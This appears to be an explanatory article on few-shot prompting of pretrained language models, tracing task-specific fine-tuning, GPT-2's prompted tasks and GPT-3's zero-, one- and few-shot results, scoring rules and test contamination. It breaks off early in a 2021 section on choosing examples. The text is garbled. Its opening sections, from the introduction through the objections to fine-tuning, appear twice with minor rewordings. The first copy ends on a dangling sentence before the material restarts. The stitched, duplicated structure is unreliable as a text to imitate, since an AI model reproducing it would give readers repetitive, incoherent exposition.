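# Few-shot prompting of pretrained language models and the shift to instruction-following training

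## Pretrained language models and task-specific fine-tuning before 2020

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Few-shot prompting gets the model to do a task, such as translating a sentence, by putting a few solved examples in its input, followed by an unsolved one. The technique became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. From 2021, developers increasingly trained models to follow plain instructions, partly to spare users the work of writing examples. Both developments were reactions to the usual practice in 2018 and 2019, which was to retrain a language model for each task on thousands of examples that people had labelled with the right answer.

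### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A tokenizer divides the text into these tokens. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The splits need not match the ones a linguist would make. GPT-3 represents 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41".

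Take the text "The cat is on the". A model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next (OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 50,257 of them). "Roof", "table" and "mat" should each get a fair share, and "of" next to nothing. To write, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text. Earlier text matters too. If the sentence before was about firemen fetching a ladder, "roof" becomes a much better bet, and all prompting rests on that effect. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps, where the upright bar means "given":

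p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come out of a long calculation with adjustable numbers, the model's weights (or parameters). GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Training sets their values. The program predicts each token of a real passage from the tokens before it, compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and nudges the weights so that this token would have scored a little higher. OpenAI's first GPT model dates from 2018, and Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, wrote the quantity to maximise as

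Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here Θ stands for the weights and k for the context window, the largest number of preceding tokens the model can use to make a prediction. The window was 512 tokens in the first GPT, 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3.

This kind of training needs no human labels, because the next word of the passage is the right answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls it self-supervised learning for that reason. Not having to label data made very large training sets practical. The first GPT learned from more than 7,000 unpublished books, and GPT-2 from about 8 million web documents. This stage is called pretraining. A model with no other training is called a pretrained model or base model, and it only continues text.

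### One fine-tuned model per task

Fine-tuning continues training the model on a different dataset, usually a much smaller one with answers supplied by people. A standard task of the period was natural language inference, in which the system decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Radford and colleagues joined the two sentences into one string with a dollar sign between them and ran it through the pretrained network. A small added output layer turned the network's final internal state into a probability for each of the three labels. They adjusted all the weights, old and new, to make the correct labels more probable. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

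Pretraining raised the fine-tuned model's average score over eight tasks to 74.7 points, from 59.9 for the same network trained only on the labelled data.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), from Google, used the same two stages with a different pretraining task. The researchers selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT was therefore poorly suited to continuing text, but it was very good at tasks that involve judging existing text. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, compared with 72.8 for the first GPT.

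Each task had its own copy of the model, with its own weights. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) covers nine tasks, with training sets ranging from 634 to 393,000 examples. Labeled data was the main expense, since fine-tuning took little computing time. Devlin and colleagues reported that the fine-tuning for any result in their paper took an hour or less on a single Google machine-learning processor.

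### Three objections to fine-tuning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argue against this practice on three grounds in the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. One is the amount of data it requires. Strong performance typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, which had to be collected afresh for each new task. Large labelled datasets are hard to come by for many of the jobs people might want a model to do, such as correcting grammar or critiquing a short story. GLUE illustrates the point, since Wang and colleagues built it entirely from existing datasets. The benchmarks measured progress on tasks that already had labels and gave little information about other tasks.

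They also objected that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental patterns in it, so that its test score overstates its skill. By 2020 there was good evidence for this, much of it from natural language inference. To build the main datasets, researchers had shown paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might be true. Workers in a hurry fell into habits, such as using negation to write contradictions. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premises, but the classifier still got 67% right on one dataset and about 53% on another,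 where always guessing the most common label gets around 35%.

That shows that models could use shortcuts, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether they did. The suspected shortcut was to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". BERT, fine-tuned on one of the big inference datasets, scored 84% on that dataset's own test. On sentence pairs constructed so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of pair, where random guessing would score 50%. Online workers got 77% of such pairs right.

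Performance collapsed even more completely on a test of arguments, in which the system must choose which of two assumptions makes a reason support a claim. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. But the word "not" appeared more often in correct assumptions than in wrong ones, and there were other cues like it. Niven and Kao balanced the test set so that such words favoured neither answer, and the best score fell to 53% (*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, 2019).

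I would not read these results as a verdict on fine-tuning as such.

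## Pretrained language models and task-specific fine-tuning before 2020

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Few-shot prompting gets a model to do a task, such as translating a sentence, by placing a few solved examples in its input, followed by an unsolved one. The technique became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. From 2021, developers increasingly trained models to follow plain instructions, partly to spare users the work of writing examples. Both developments were reactions to the usual practice in 2018 and 2019, which was to retrain a language model for each job on thousands of cases that people had labelled with the right answer.

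### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A component called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The pieces need not match the ones a linguist would choose. GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into two, "9" and "41".

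Take the text "The cat is on the". A model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next (OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 50,257 of them). "Roof", "table" and "mat" should each get a fair share, and "of" next to nothing. To write, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text. Earlier text matters too. If the sentence before was about firefighters fetching a ladder, "roof" becomes a much better bet, and all prompting rests on that effect. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps, where the upright bar means "given":

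p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come out of a long calculation with adjustable numbers, the model's weights (or parameters). GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Training sets their values. The program predicts each token of a real passage from the tokens before it, compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and nudges the weights so that this token would have scored a little higher. OpenAI's first GPT model dates from 2018, and Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, wrote the quantity to maximise as

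Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here Θ stands for the weights and k for the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can use at once. The window was 512 tokens in the first GPT, 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3.

This kind of training needs no human labels, because the next word of the passage is the right answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), calls it self-supervised learning for that reason. Not needing labels made very large training sets practical. The first GPT learned from more than 7,000 unpublished books, and GPT-2 from about 8 million web documents. This stage is called pretraining. A model that has had no other training is called a pretrained model or base model, and it only continues text.

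### One fine-tuned model per task

Fine-tuning continues training on a different dataset, usually a much smaller one with answers supplied by people. In natural language inference, a standard task of the period, the system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Radford and colleagues joined the two sentences with a dollar sign and ran the resulting string through the pretrained network. A small added output layer turned the network's final internal state into a probability for each of the three labels. They then adjusted all the weights, old and new, to make the correct labels more probable. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

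The pretrained model averaged 74.7 points over eight tasks after fine-tuning, while the same network trained only on the labelled data averaged 59.9.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) used the same two stages in *BERT*, but with a different pretraining task. They selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT was therefore poor at continuing text but very good at judging it. On GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, it scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for the first GPT.

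Each task had its own copy of the model, with its own weights. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists nine tasks, with training sets ranging from 634 to 393,000 examples. Labeling the examples was a greater expense than computing time. Devlin and colleagues report that the fine-tuning for any result in their paper took an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors for machine learning.

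### Three objections to fine-tuning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, raised three objections to task-specific fine-tuning. One was that each new task needed its own labelled dataset, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for strong performance. Datasets that large are hard to collect for many tasks people might want a model to do, such as correcting grammar or critiquing a short story. GLUE illustrates the problem, since Wang and colleagues built it entirely from existing datasets, and so it measured progress only on tasks that already had labelled data.

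They also complained that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental patterns in it, so its test score overstates its skill. By 2020 there was good evidence for this, much of it from natural language inference. To build the main datasets, researchers had shown paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might be true. The workers fell into habits, such as using negation to write contradictions. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the task can't be done properly without the premises, the classifier got 67% right on one dataset and about 53% on another,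 where always guessing the most common label gets around 35%.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models took these shortcuts. They suspected that models assumed a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". BERT, fine-tuned on one of the big inference datasets, scored 84% on that dataset's own test. On sentence pairs constructed so that the rule gives the wrong answer, it scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of pair, where guessing would give 50%. Online workers got 77% of such pairs right.

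In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao tested BERT on choosing which of two assumptions makes a reason support a claim. Its best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. But the word "not" and other similar cues appeared more often in correct assumptions than in wrong ones. On a test set that balanced such words across right and wrong answers, BERT's best score was 53%.

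These results point to a problem with the datasets more than with fine-tuning itself. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs of the difficult kinds to the training data, BERT got nearly all of their constructed test right. When they left some kinds out of training, BERT handled several of those but failed completely on others. Fixing each weakness that someone happened to find therefore took more data of the right kind, which raises the complaint about cost again.

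The remaining objection was that a person can usually do a new language task after a short request, such as "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad", or after one or two examples. As an argument about efficiency this is a bit loose, because an adult has decades of experience with language. But a pretrained model had also learned from a great deal of text, and it still needed thousands of labelled sentences. Brown and colleagues also objected on practical grounds, because people switch between tasks in the middle of a conversation and a separate set of weights for each task makes that awkward.

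### Giving GPT-2 a task in words

OpenAI's researchers had been trying to use pretrained models for tasks without fine-tuning them. In a side experiment in the 2018 paper on the first GPT, Radford and colleagues had the model classify sentences from film reviews by adding "very" to the end of each and checking whether "positive" or "negative" was the more likely next token. A year later, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, made performing tasks without fine-tuning its main focus.

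The GPT-2 team reasoned that web pages contain many tasks with the answers attached, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation or a long post followed by a summary, so a model that predicts such pages well must have learned something about translating and summarising. A user could then get an answer by writing text that the answer would naturally follow. For summaries, the team put "TL;DR:" after a news article, since people online use this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" to introduce a short version. The model generated 100 tokens, and the team kept the first three sentences. For translation, the prompt contained pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a final English sentence and an equals sign for the model to continue from.

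The scores for four tasks follow. ROUGE, BLEU and F1 all measure, in different ways, how far the output overlaps with a reference answer.

| Task | Text in the prompt | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 (ROUGE average) | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article; 32.8 for the best trained system |
| Questions about a document | Document, conversation so far, then "A:" | 55 (F1) | 89 for people |
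| French to English | Example pairs, then the new sentence | 11.5 (BLEU) | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Factual questions (the Natural Questions dataset) | Example questions with answers, then the new question | 4.1% correct | 30% to 50% for systems that look up documents |

Removing the "TL;DR:" cue lowered GPT-2's summary score to 15.0. Even with the cue, its summaries scored barely better than sentences picked at random, too poorly to be useful, and they confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. Its French-to-English result is more impressive than it looks, because the team had filtered non-English pages out of the training data and found only about 10 megabytes of French left. From English to French, GPT-2 did slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

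GPT-2 did best at answering questions about a document, where it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. Even on this task, Radford and colleagues noticed that it often answered a "who" question with some name from the document. So dropping fine-tuning does not eliminate shortcuts, although the model must have learned them from general text rather than from one narrow dataset.

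OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, described these results as surprising and achieved "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way", but acknowledged that specialised systems did better. The GPT-2 paper called the performance "far from use-able" in practice. One encouraging sign was that the largest version of the model did about five times as well on the factual questions as the smallest, which had 117 million weights and got no more than 1% right.

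### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

The GPT-2 team used the word "zero-shot" for all of these experiments, in the sense that the model had no training on the task. Yet two of the prompts in the table contain solved examples. Brown and colleagues pointed out the ambiguity and sorted the terms by what is in the prompt:

- **Zero-shot:** a description of the task in ordinary language, and no examples.
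- **One-shot:** a description and one example.
- **Few-shot:** several examples, followed by the new case. For GPT-3 that typically meant 10 to 100, as many as would fit in its context window.

By these definitions, GPT-2's summaries were zero-shot, while its translations and its answers to factual questions, 4% of which were correct, were few-shot. One-shot has its own name because it is close to how people explain tasks to each other, for instance when a researcher shows a hired worker one finished item before handing over the rest. Zero-shot can be unfairly hard, since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres might not know which columns to include.

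Fine-tuning and prompting can both use an example such as "the house = la maison", but only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The example goes into a dataset, and the training procedure uses it to compute a small change to the weights, which remains even when the example is no longer present. In a prompt, the same example is just part of the input text. It shifts the model's output probabilities for that run only, and removing it removes its effect. Brown and colleagues call this use of examples in a prompt in-context learning.

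Examples in a prompt therefore take up room in the context window, and the user has to supply them again with every new question. But one set of weights can serve every task, and changing the task only requires changing the prompt. GPT-2's results were too weak to justify this trade-off, and Brown and colleagues described them as "far inferior to fine-tuning". However, the largest language models had grown from about 100 million weights in 2018 to 17 billion by early 2020, and each increase had improved the text they wrote or their scores on tasks. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability to use a prompt would also improve with size, and they trained a model with 175 billion weights to test this.

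## GPT-3 in 2020: giving a task by examples in the prompt

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained to measure the effect of size. The smallest had 125 million weights and the largest 175 billion. All eight closely followed GPT-2's design and learned from 300 billion tokens of text, mostly web pages. The team tested them without fine-tuning on more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tasks of its own, putting no examples, one, or several in the prompt.

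### Building a few-shot prompt

To put one test question to the model, the team's program first drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set, the labelled data that fine-tuning would have used. It wrote each example in a fixed format and joined them with one or two line breaks. For some tasks a sentence describing the task came first. Then it added the new input in the same format and stopped where the answer should begin. The model estimated what comes next, as it does with any text, and the program took the answer from that estimate. With x for an input and y for its answer, the quantity of interest is

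P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the method as choosing, from a fixed list of possible answers, the one that scores highest given the whole prompt.

A small prompt for classifying film reviews, with K = 2, could look like this:

```
Review: A warm, funny film.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: I walked out after twenty minutes.
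Sentiment: Negative

Review: Slow to start, but I loved the ending.
Sentiment:
```

The table gives invented probabilities for the token after the last colon, with the two examples in place and with only the final review.

| Next token (invented figures) | With the examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Negative | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Mixed | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All other tokens | 0.12 | 0.85 |

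Without examples, most of the probability goes to other text that could follow "Sentiment:", such as a mark out of ten or the start of a sentence. The examples shift most of that probability to the two labels and change the balance between them. If the program compares only "Positive" and "Negative", the share of "Positive" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% with the examples and 0.06 / 0.10 = 60% without. The program would therefore choose "Positive" both times, although a model writing freely without examples would probably produce neither label.

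The labels in this prompt are ordinary words, chosen to carry some meaning. For tasks with two possible answers, Brown and colleagues used labels such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

For most tasks, the evaluation program drew new examples for every test question. GPT-3's score on these tasks is therefore an average over many prompts and gives little idea of how well any single prompt would work. Later experiments showed that a prompt's performance can depend heavily on the order and format of its examples.

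### Choosing the number of examples

The examples, the new input and the answer must all fit into the context window of 2,048 tokens, which is why K, the number of examples, was usually between 10 and 100. With 64 examples, as in the factual question tasks, each example must average under 32 tokens. The team used 100 examples for short word puzzles but only 5 for QuAC, a dataset of conversations about long passages.

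More examples usually helped, though not always. Where a task came with a separate development set (labelled data for adjusting a method before the final test), the team tried a few values of K on it and ran the best one on the test set. This is sensible, but it uses more labelled data than "few-shot" implies. Someone with only 64 labelled examples could not have drawn a different 64 for each question, or checked on other labelled data whether 32 would have been better.

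### Turning probabilities into answers

Reading off an answer is easy when every option is a single token but harder when the options are phrases, because a phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each extra token makes the product smaller. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes the resulting bias towards short options. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the options are "Bad", one token with probability 0.10, and "Very good", two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The product for "Very good" is 0.08, so "Bad" is chosen, even though the model gave each word of "Very good" a higher probability than "Bad".

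For most multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues compared the likelihood per token instead. For an answer of n tokens, that is

(1/n) × Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | prompt, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

This gives −2.30 for "Bad" and −1.26 for "Very good", and the higher value wins.

Averaging does not help when an option is worded in a rare way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of the probability for the right idea goes to "Bathtub", which is not an option. A common word like "Cup" can then receive a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath".

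On three datasets (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE), the GPT-3 team corrected for this by dividing by the probability of the same answer after a neutral cue, either "Answer:" or "A:":

P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | "A:")

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Cup" has probability 0.004 after the question and 0.002 after the bare cue, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. The question doubles the probability of "Cup" but makes "Whirlpool bath" a hundred times as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" scores higher.

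How much does the choice of rule matter? Brown and colleagues chose the correction because it did better on development data, but did not publish a comparison. Holtzman and colleagues ran one on the largest GPT-3 without examples, using a cue adapted to each task in place of "A:". Some of their accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Per token | Divided by a task cue |
|---|---|---|---|
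| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text goes on) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

No scoring rule is best on every test, and the differences between rules are large. On OpenBookQA, changing the rule changes the score by about 25 points, while in the GPT-3 paper, going from no examples to 100 raised it by about 8 points, from 57.6 to 65.4. A GPT-3 score on a multiple-choice test therefore depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the model.

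For puzzles about what a word refers to, Brown and colleagues compared the likelihood of the text after each possible answer, rather than the likelihood of the answers themselves. In one puzzle, Grace trades her sweater for a jacket because she thinks it "looks dowdy on her". The program replaced "it" with "sweater", then "jacket", and compared how likely "looks dowdy on her" was after each. It scored the same words both times, so their length and rarity didn't affect the comparison.

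Tasks with free-form answers, such as translation, have no list of options to compare, so the team generated answers using beam search with a width of four. This method extends each of the four most promising partial answers by possible next tokens and keeps the best four results, repeating until the answers are complete. A length penalty adjusts for the disadvantage of longer answers. The team then compared the highest-scoring answer with reference answers, using exact match or the F1 and BLEU overlap scores, depending on the dataset.

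### Scores with zero, one and several examples

The clearest results come from three sets of factual questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up. The comparison model, T5, has 11 billion parameters. Other researchers had fine-tuned it on each dataset after extra pretraining aimed at question answering. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot (K = 64) | Fine-tuned T5 |
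|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |

GPT-2 had scored 4.1% on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 with one example matched a fine-tuned system that searched an index of 21 million documents, and with 64 examples it outperformed that system.

In the WebQuestions row, examples nearly tripled the score. Sixty-four unrelated questions and answers are very unlikely to contain the answer to the next one, so the model's weights must already have held many facts that it failed to produce in an acceptable form without examples. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in this dataset, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had learned from. Examples in their appendix show how much answer style can vary. For a Natural Questions item about who played Tess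 in *Touched by an Angel*, the sample answer is the actress's full birth name, with the dates of her birth and death, followed by her stage name, a format that would be hard to guess from the question. For a TriviaQA question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, the accepted answers include "duchamp", "R.Mutt" and many other variants. This flexibility may be part of why examples added only 7 points on TriviaQA.

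Results on other tasks were similarly uneven. GPT-2 had scored 55 on the conversational questions about a document. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, so nearly all of the improvement came from the model. In French-to-English translation, GPT-3's BLEU score rose from 21.2 with no examples to 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. Some of the first increase may come from the wording, because the zero-shot prompt was phrased as a question, "What is the … translation of" the sentence, while the others used the pattern of a sentence, an equals sign and its translation.

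On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 after training on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Brown and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT. GPT-3 therefore needed far less labelled data for these tasks, but the result doesn't show that prompting beats fine-tuning, because GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of this BERT and 16 times the size of T5. A fair test would have compared prompting GPT-3 with fine-tuning it, which the team left for later.

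### LAMBADA and what examples convey

LAMBADA is a set of passages with the last word missing, chosen so that filling it in requires reading the whole passage. In one, two people walking through the dark find a step cut into the rock. The woman raises her torch and says "there's more than a", and the missing word is "step". A language model can continue this fluently in many other ways, such as "hundred of them", because nothing in the text indicates that the next word must be the last. GPT-2's developers had addressed this with a filter that excluded words usually followed by more text.

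Brown and colleagues used the prompt instead. They rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob", and put 15 solved ones before the new passage. The examples showed that the answer is exactly one word. The results for the largest model were:

- **Zero-shot**, with the passage as plain text: 76.2%
- **One-shot**, with blanks: 72.5%
- **Few-shot**, with blanks: 86.4%

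The best earlier system had scored 68.0%.

One example did worse than none for all eight models. The team guessed that a model needs several examples to recognise the pattern, which is plausible because a single blank followed by an arrow and a name could illustrate many rules. But the zero-shot prompt had no blanks, so the drop combines the effect of one example with the effect of an unfamiliar format. Pretrained models are best at continuing plain prose, and a row of underscores in the middle may hurt performance until the model has seen enough examples to tell what it is for. A zero-shot run with blanks would have separated the two effects, but the paper does not report one. It lists a score of 77.8% for a version without blanks, apparently also with several examples, which is barely above the zero-shot result. So neither the blanks nor the examples helped much alone. The blanks marked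 that one word was missing, but the model needed the examples to learn what they meant.

Examples can also convey a genre. When the team gave GPT-3 the proposed opening of a news story, it often continued as if the line were a tweet, adding replies and follow-up tweets. When the prompt contained three complete news articles followed by a new title and subtitle, GPT-3 reliably produced short articles. The team then gave about 80 people a quiz of 25 articles, roughly half of them by GPT-3. Participants told the two kinds apart 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, the figure was 86%.

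A single human-written correction in the prompt was enough to get GPT-3 to correct grammar, a task for which labelled data is hard to find. It changed "The patient was died" to "The patient died". It also dropped the word "cheap" from a sentence about John renting a house cheap, which changed the meaning. The example showed that the output should be better English, but not that it should keep the original meaning.

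### Larger models gained more from examples

On LAMBADA, putting 15 examples in the prompt helped the largest model but lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0%. The model with 2.7 billion weights improved from 67.1% to 78.1%, and every larger model also gained. Brown and colleagues had hoped for this pattern. Across their tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew, which they took as a sign that larger models are better at using examples.

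The gain from examples in percentage points, for four of the eight sizes:

| Dataset | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| SuperGLUE (average) | 9.6 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |

The largest model breaks the pattern on TriviaQA. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 41.8% for the second-largest model to 64.3% for the largest, which left less room for examples to improve it. If examples help partly by clarifying what kind of answer is expected, a model that needs less clarification will gain less from them, however well it uses a prompt.

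The finding that larger models gain more from examples also depends on measuring gains in percentage points. On WebQuestions, examples multiplied the smallest model's score by about 3.1 (from 1.8% to 5.5%) and the largest model's by about 2.9. The largest model gained 27 points, which no prompt could produce in a model that has stored few facts. The growing gap therefore partly reflects how much larger models know, and it is weaker evidence of greater skill with examples than it appears to be on a graph. Brown and colleagues warned against treating their average over 42 benchmarks as a rigorous measure.

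Better evidence comes from tasks that require almost no factual knowledge, such as removing random symbols from a word to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". The largest model got 8.3% right with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. With 100 examples, the next largest model got 27.3% and the smallest 0.1%. The task is so artificial that the training data probably contained little like it. (Whether examples teach a model a new task or help it recognise an old one is a separate dispute.) Reversing the letters of a word seems no harder to a person, but no model scored above 0.5% on it, with or without examples. The models handle text as tokens that often cover several letters, which makes spelling puzzles harder for them.

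Arithmetic also improved sharply. The largest model added two-digit numbers correctly 76.9% of the time with no examples and every time with 50, while the model with 13 billion weights reached 55.5% with 50 examples. With five-digit numbers, the largest model got only about one in ten right.

### Tasks where examples did not help

Natural language inference, the standard task of the fine-tuning period, was one of GPT-3's worst. ANLI is a set of these problems that researchers collected in three rounds specifically to defeat language models. Guessing gets a third of them right. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, while the best fine-tuned systems scored 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3%. The examples made a visible difference only in the third round, where GPT-3 scored 34.5% without any.

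RACE consists of reading comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils. On the high-school part, GPT-3 scored 45.5% with no examples and 46.8% with several, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%. On the middle-school part, its score fell from 58.4% to 58.1% with examples. Examples raised its F1 on QuAC from 41.5 to 44.3, compared with 74.4 for the best fine-tuned system.

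A poor score could mean that the prompt failed to convey the task. Brown and colleagues checked this on WiC, another task on which GPT-3 did poorly, which is to decide whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and none of several other phrasings did well. They noticed that many of the failures involved comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that the cause might be that GPT-3, unlike BERT, processes each word using only what comes before it. They did not test this by training a BERT-like model of the same size. In LAMBADA and WebQuestions, the examples showed what form the answer should take, which the question did not. In RACE, the model does not have to find the right form, because the program supplies four possible answers and compares their scores. The model seems to lack the ability to work out which answer is right, and a few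 more solved exams in the prompt did not provide it.

### Test questions in the training data

GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the public web, which also contains many of the tests. A model can score well from memory if its training data included the test questions and their answers. The team tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug in the filter left some in, especially in long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

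The team instead looked for test items that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 8 to 13 words long, and recalculated each score without them. On LAMBADA this flagged 43% of the passages, but the score was 86.0% on the rest and 86.4% on the full set. TriviaQA and WebQuestions scores also barely changed. In QuAC and two other reading datasets, the search flagged over 90% of items, but every match the team inspected contained only the passage, without the questions and answers. The team marked two results as suspect: a set of pronoun puzzles like the sweater-and-jacket one, 132 of which were in the training data, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, where the score fell by 3 points on the clean items. The team dropped several other tests because the training data contained nearly all the items in each.

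This check was careful by the standards of 2020, and it makes it unlikely that memorization explains the main results. But the clean items might happen to be easier than the others, which would hide an effect of memorization, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged. A search for identical runs of words also misses paraphrased questions. Contamination is a smaller worry for comparisons between zero-shot and few-shot scores, because the same weights produced both, so any memorized text was available in both cases.

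### The limits of predicting text

Near the end of the paper, Brown and colleagues questioned the pretraining objective because it gives every token equal weight. In a sentence stating when a treaty took effect, predicting "the" correctly counts as much as predicting the year correctly, although a reader cares far more about the year.

The team also complained that users have to recast a task as a prediction problem to give it to a pretrained model, as with the blanks and arrows in the LAMBADA prompt. They thought that a useful system such as a virtual assistant should perhaps be seen as acting to achieve goals, which involves more than prediction. They expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually hit limits, if it had not already, and that it would need to be combined with another method. Their suggestions included learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement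 learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), and adding images to give the model more contact with the world.

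## The cost of writing the examples, measured from 2021

Most of GPT-3's published few-shot scores are averages over many prompts, but a person using the model in practice writes one prompt and keeps it. From early 2021, researchers measured how much scores depend on the choice of prompt and found differences of tens of percentage points in bad cases. Few-shot prompting saved most of the labelling that fine-tuning required, but users had to search for a prompt that worked, often needed more labelled data to recognise one, and paid to process the examples again with every question.

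### Choosing the examples

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew five random sets of examples for SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With four of the sets, GPT-3 got between 93.9% and 95.8% right. With the fifth it got 86.9% right, making two to three times as many errors.

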